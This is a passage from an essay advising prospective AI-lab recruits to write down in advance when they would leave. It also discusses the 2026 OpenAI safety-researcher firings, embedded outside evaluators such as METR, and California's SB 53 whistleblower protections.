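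The response to Coxon shows that people can accept a criticism and stay. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Less than three months later, Anthropic put off training its next model, so the agreement wasn't empty. But a recruit who decides in advance only what she will believe, and not what she will do, may come to believe it and keep working there anyway.

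### Writing the condition down

A recruit can make her condition harder to forget by writing it down before she accepts the job. Suppose she thinks the necessary safety work would take 12 months and wants six more in reserve. Her note could say:

- China is far behind if its best models trail America's by at least 18 months.
- The figure that counts is the middle one of three published estimates, from testers she names now.
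- She will check every six months, starting in month seven.
- If China is far behind, she will ask her managers within a month how the company plans to use its lead, and within three months move to work that doesn't make models more capable.
- A friend who doesn't work in AI has a copy and will ask about it on each date.

She needs to choose the rule for combining estimates before she sees them. If the three testers estimate 12, 18 and 22 months, the middle figure meets her condition but the lowest doesn't. Someone who wants to stay on her team could always find a reason to prefer the lowest.

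She also shouldn't demand certainty, because a rival might always find a shortcut. The possibility that the Germans would find one kept Rotblat working. Belfield treats a chance of more than 10% that the opponent will be first as large enough to matter. A recruit could write down a probability like that instead of a number of months, but her friend would find it much harder to check.

The testers should not all have the same interests, since CAISI, for example, belongs to a government that wants America to win. Test scores can miss a secret sprint, so she might add some of the signs Belfield suggests, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large movements of computing power, or a jump in government spending. The note should also name a replacement for each source in case it stops publishing.

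The first review is in month seven because, by Coxon's account, Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months. She will then lose less by leaving than she would have a few weeks earlier. She will usually have more shares still to vest, so she could also resolve not to count them as hers until they do.

The friend matters because Rotblat could not discuss his reasons with anyone after he announced that he was leaving. A recruit can explain her condition before she has any secrets to keep. If the condition uses only published figures, she can keep discussing it after she joins without revealing anything about her employer.

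New facts might give a recruit a good reason to stay that she had not thought of, and she should be free to act on it despite the note. She should write down the new reason and ask whether it would have persuaded her to take the job. Under this test, a physicist at Los Alamos would have had to ask whether the war with Japan would have persuaded him to join, and he might honestly have answered yes.

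One reader asked what Belfield meant by telling scientists not to give up their power, since the atomic scientists had used theirs very effectively for a mistaken purpose. Belfield answered that scientists shouldn't campaign for a sprint merely because it seems inevitable, and that they can leave if there turns out to be no race and they have no influence. The threat of leaving can also change what an employer does, and twenty researchers with the same written condition would be much harder to replace than one.

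Nobody has tested whether notes like this work on AI researchers. A note takes an afternoon to write, and the worst likely result is that the recruit ignores it.

### Telling people outside the company

Talking to outsiders about a company's own conduct is riskier than talking about China. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

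ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The three feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made other staff afraid to disagree openly.

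OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing something useful for safety. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it wouldn't have fired him if he hadn't sent its board a memo about poor security. Whichever side a recruit believes, she should find out in writing what she may tell an evaluator before she needs to tell it anything.

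The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors, and both leading companies have since made arrangements to do so. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

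These evaluators study the companies' own models, so they won't tell a recruit how far behind China is. They could help with the other half of her condition by reporting whether a company that said it would slow down actually did. They also reduce the need for a worried employee to leak information.

The law protects some of what a recruit might want to say, but not all of it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for making certain reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

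That list doesn't include journalists or private evaluators such as METR. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, may not count as a protected employee. SB 53 also wouldn't protect someone whose manager punished her for saying that China is 18 months behind, because China's lag is neither a danger created by the company nor a breach of the act.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company put a promise to slow down in that framework, a protected employee who saw the company break it could report this to the attorney general. A recruit negotiating a job offer could therefore ask whether the company's promise about its lead is in the framework or only in an essay by its chief executive.
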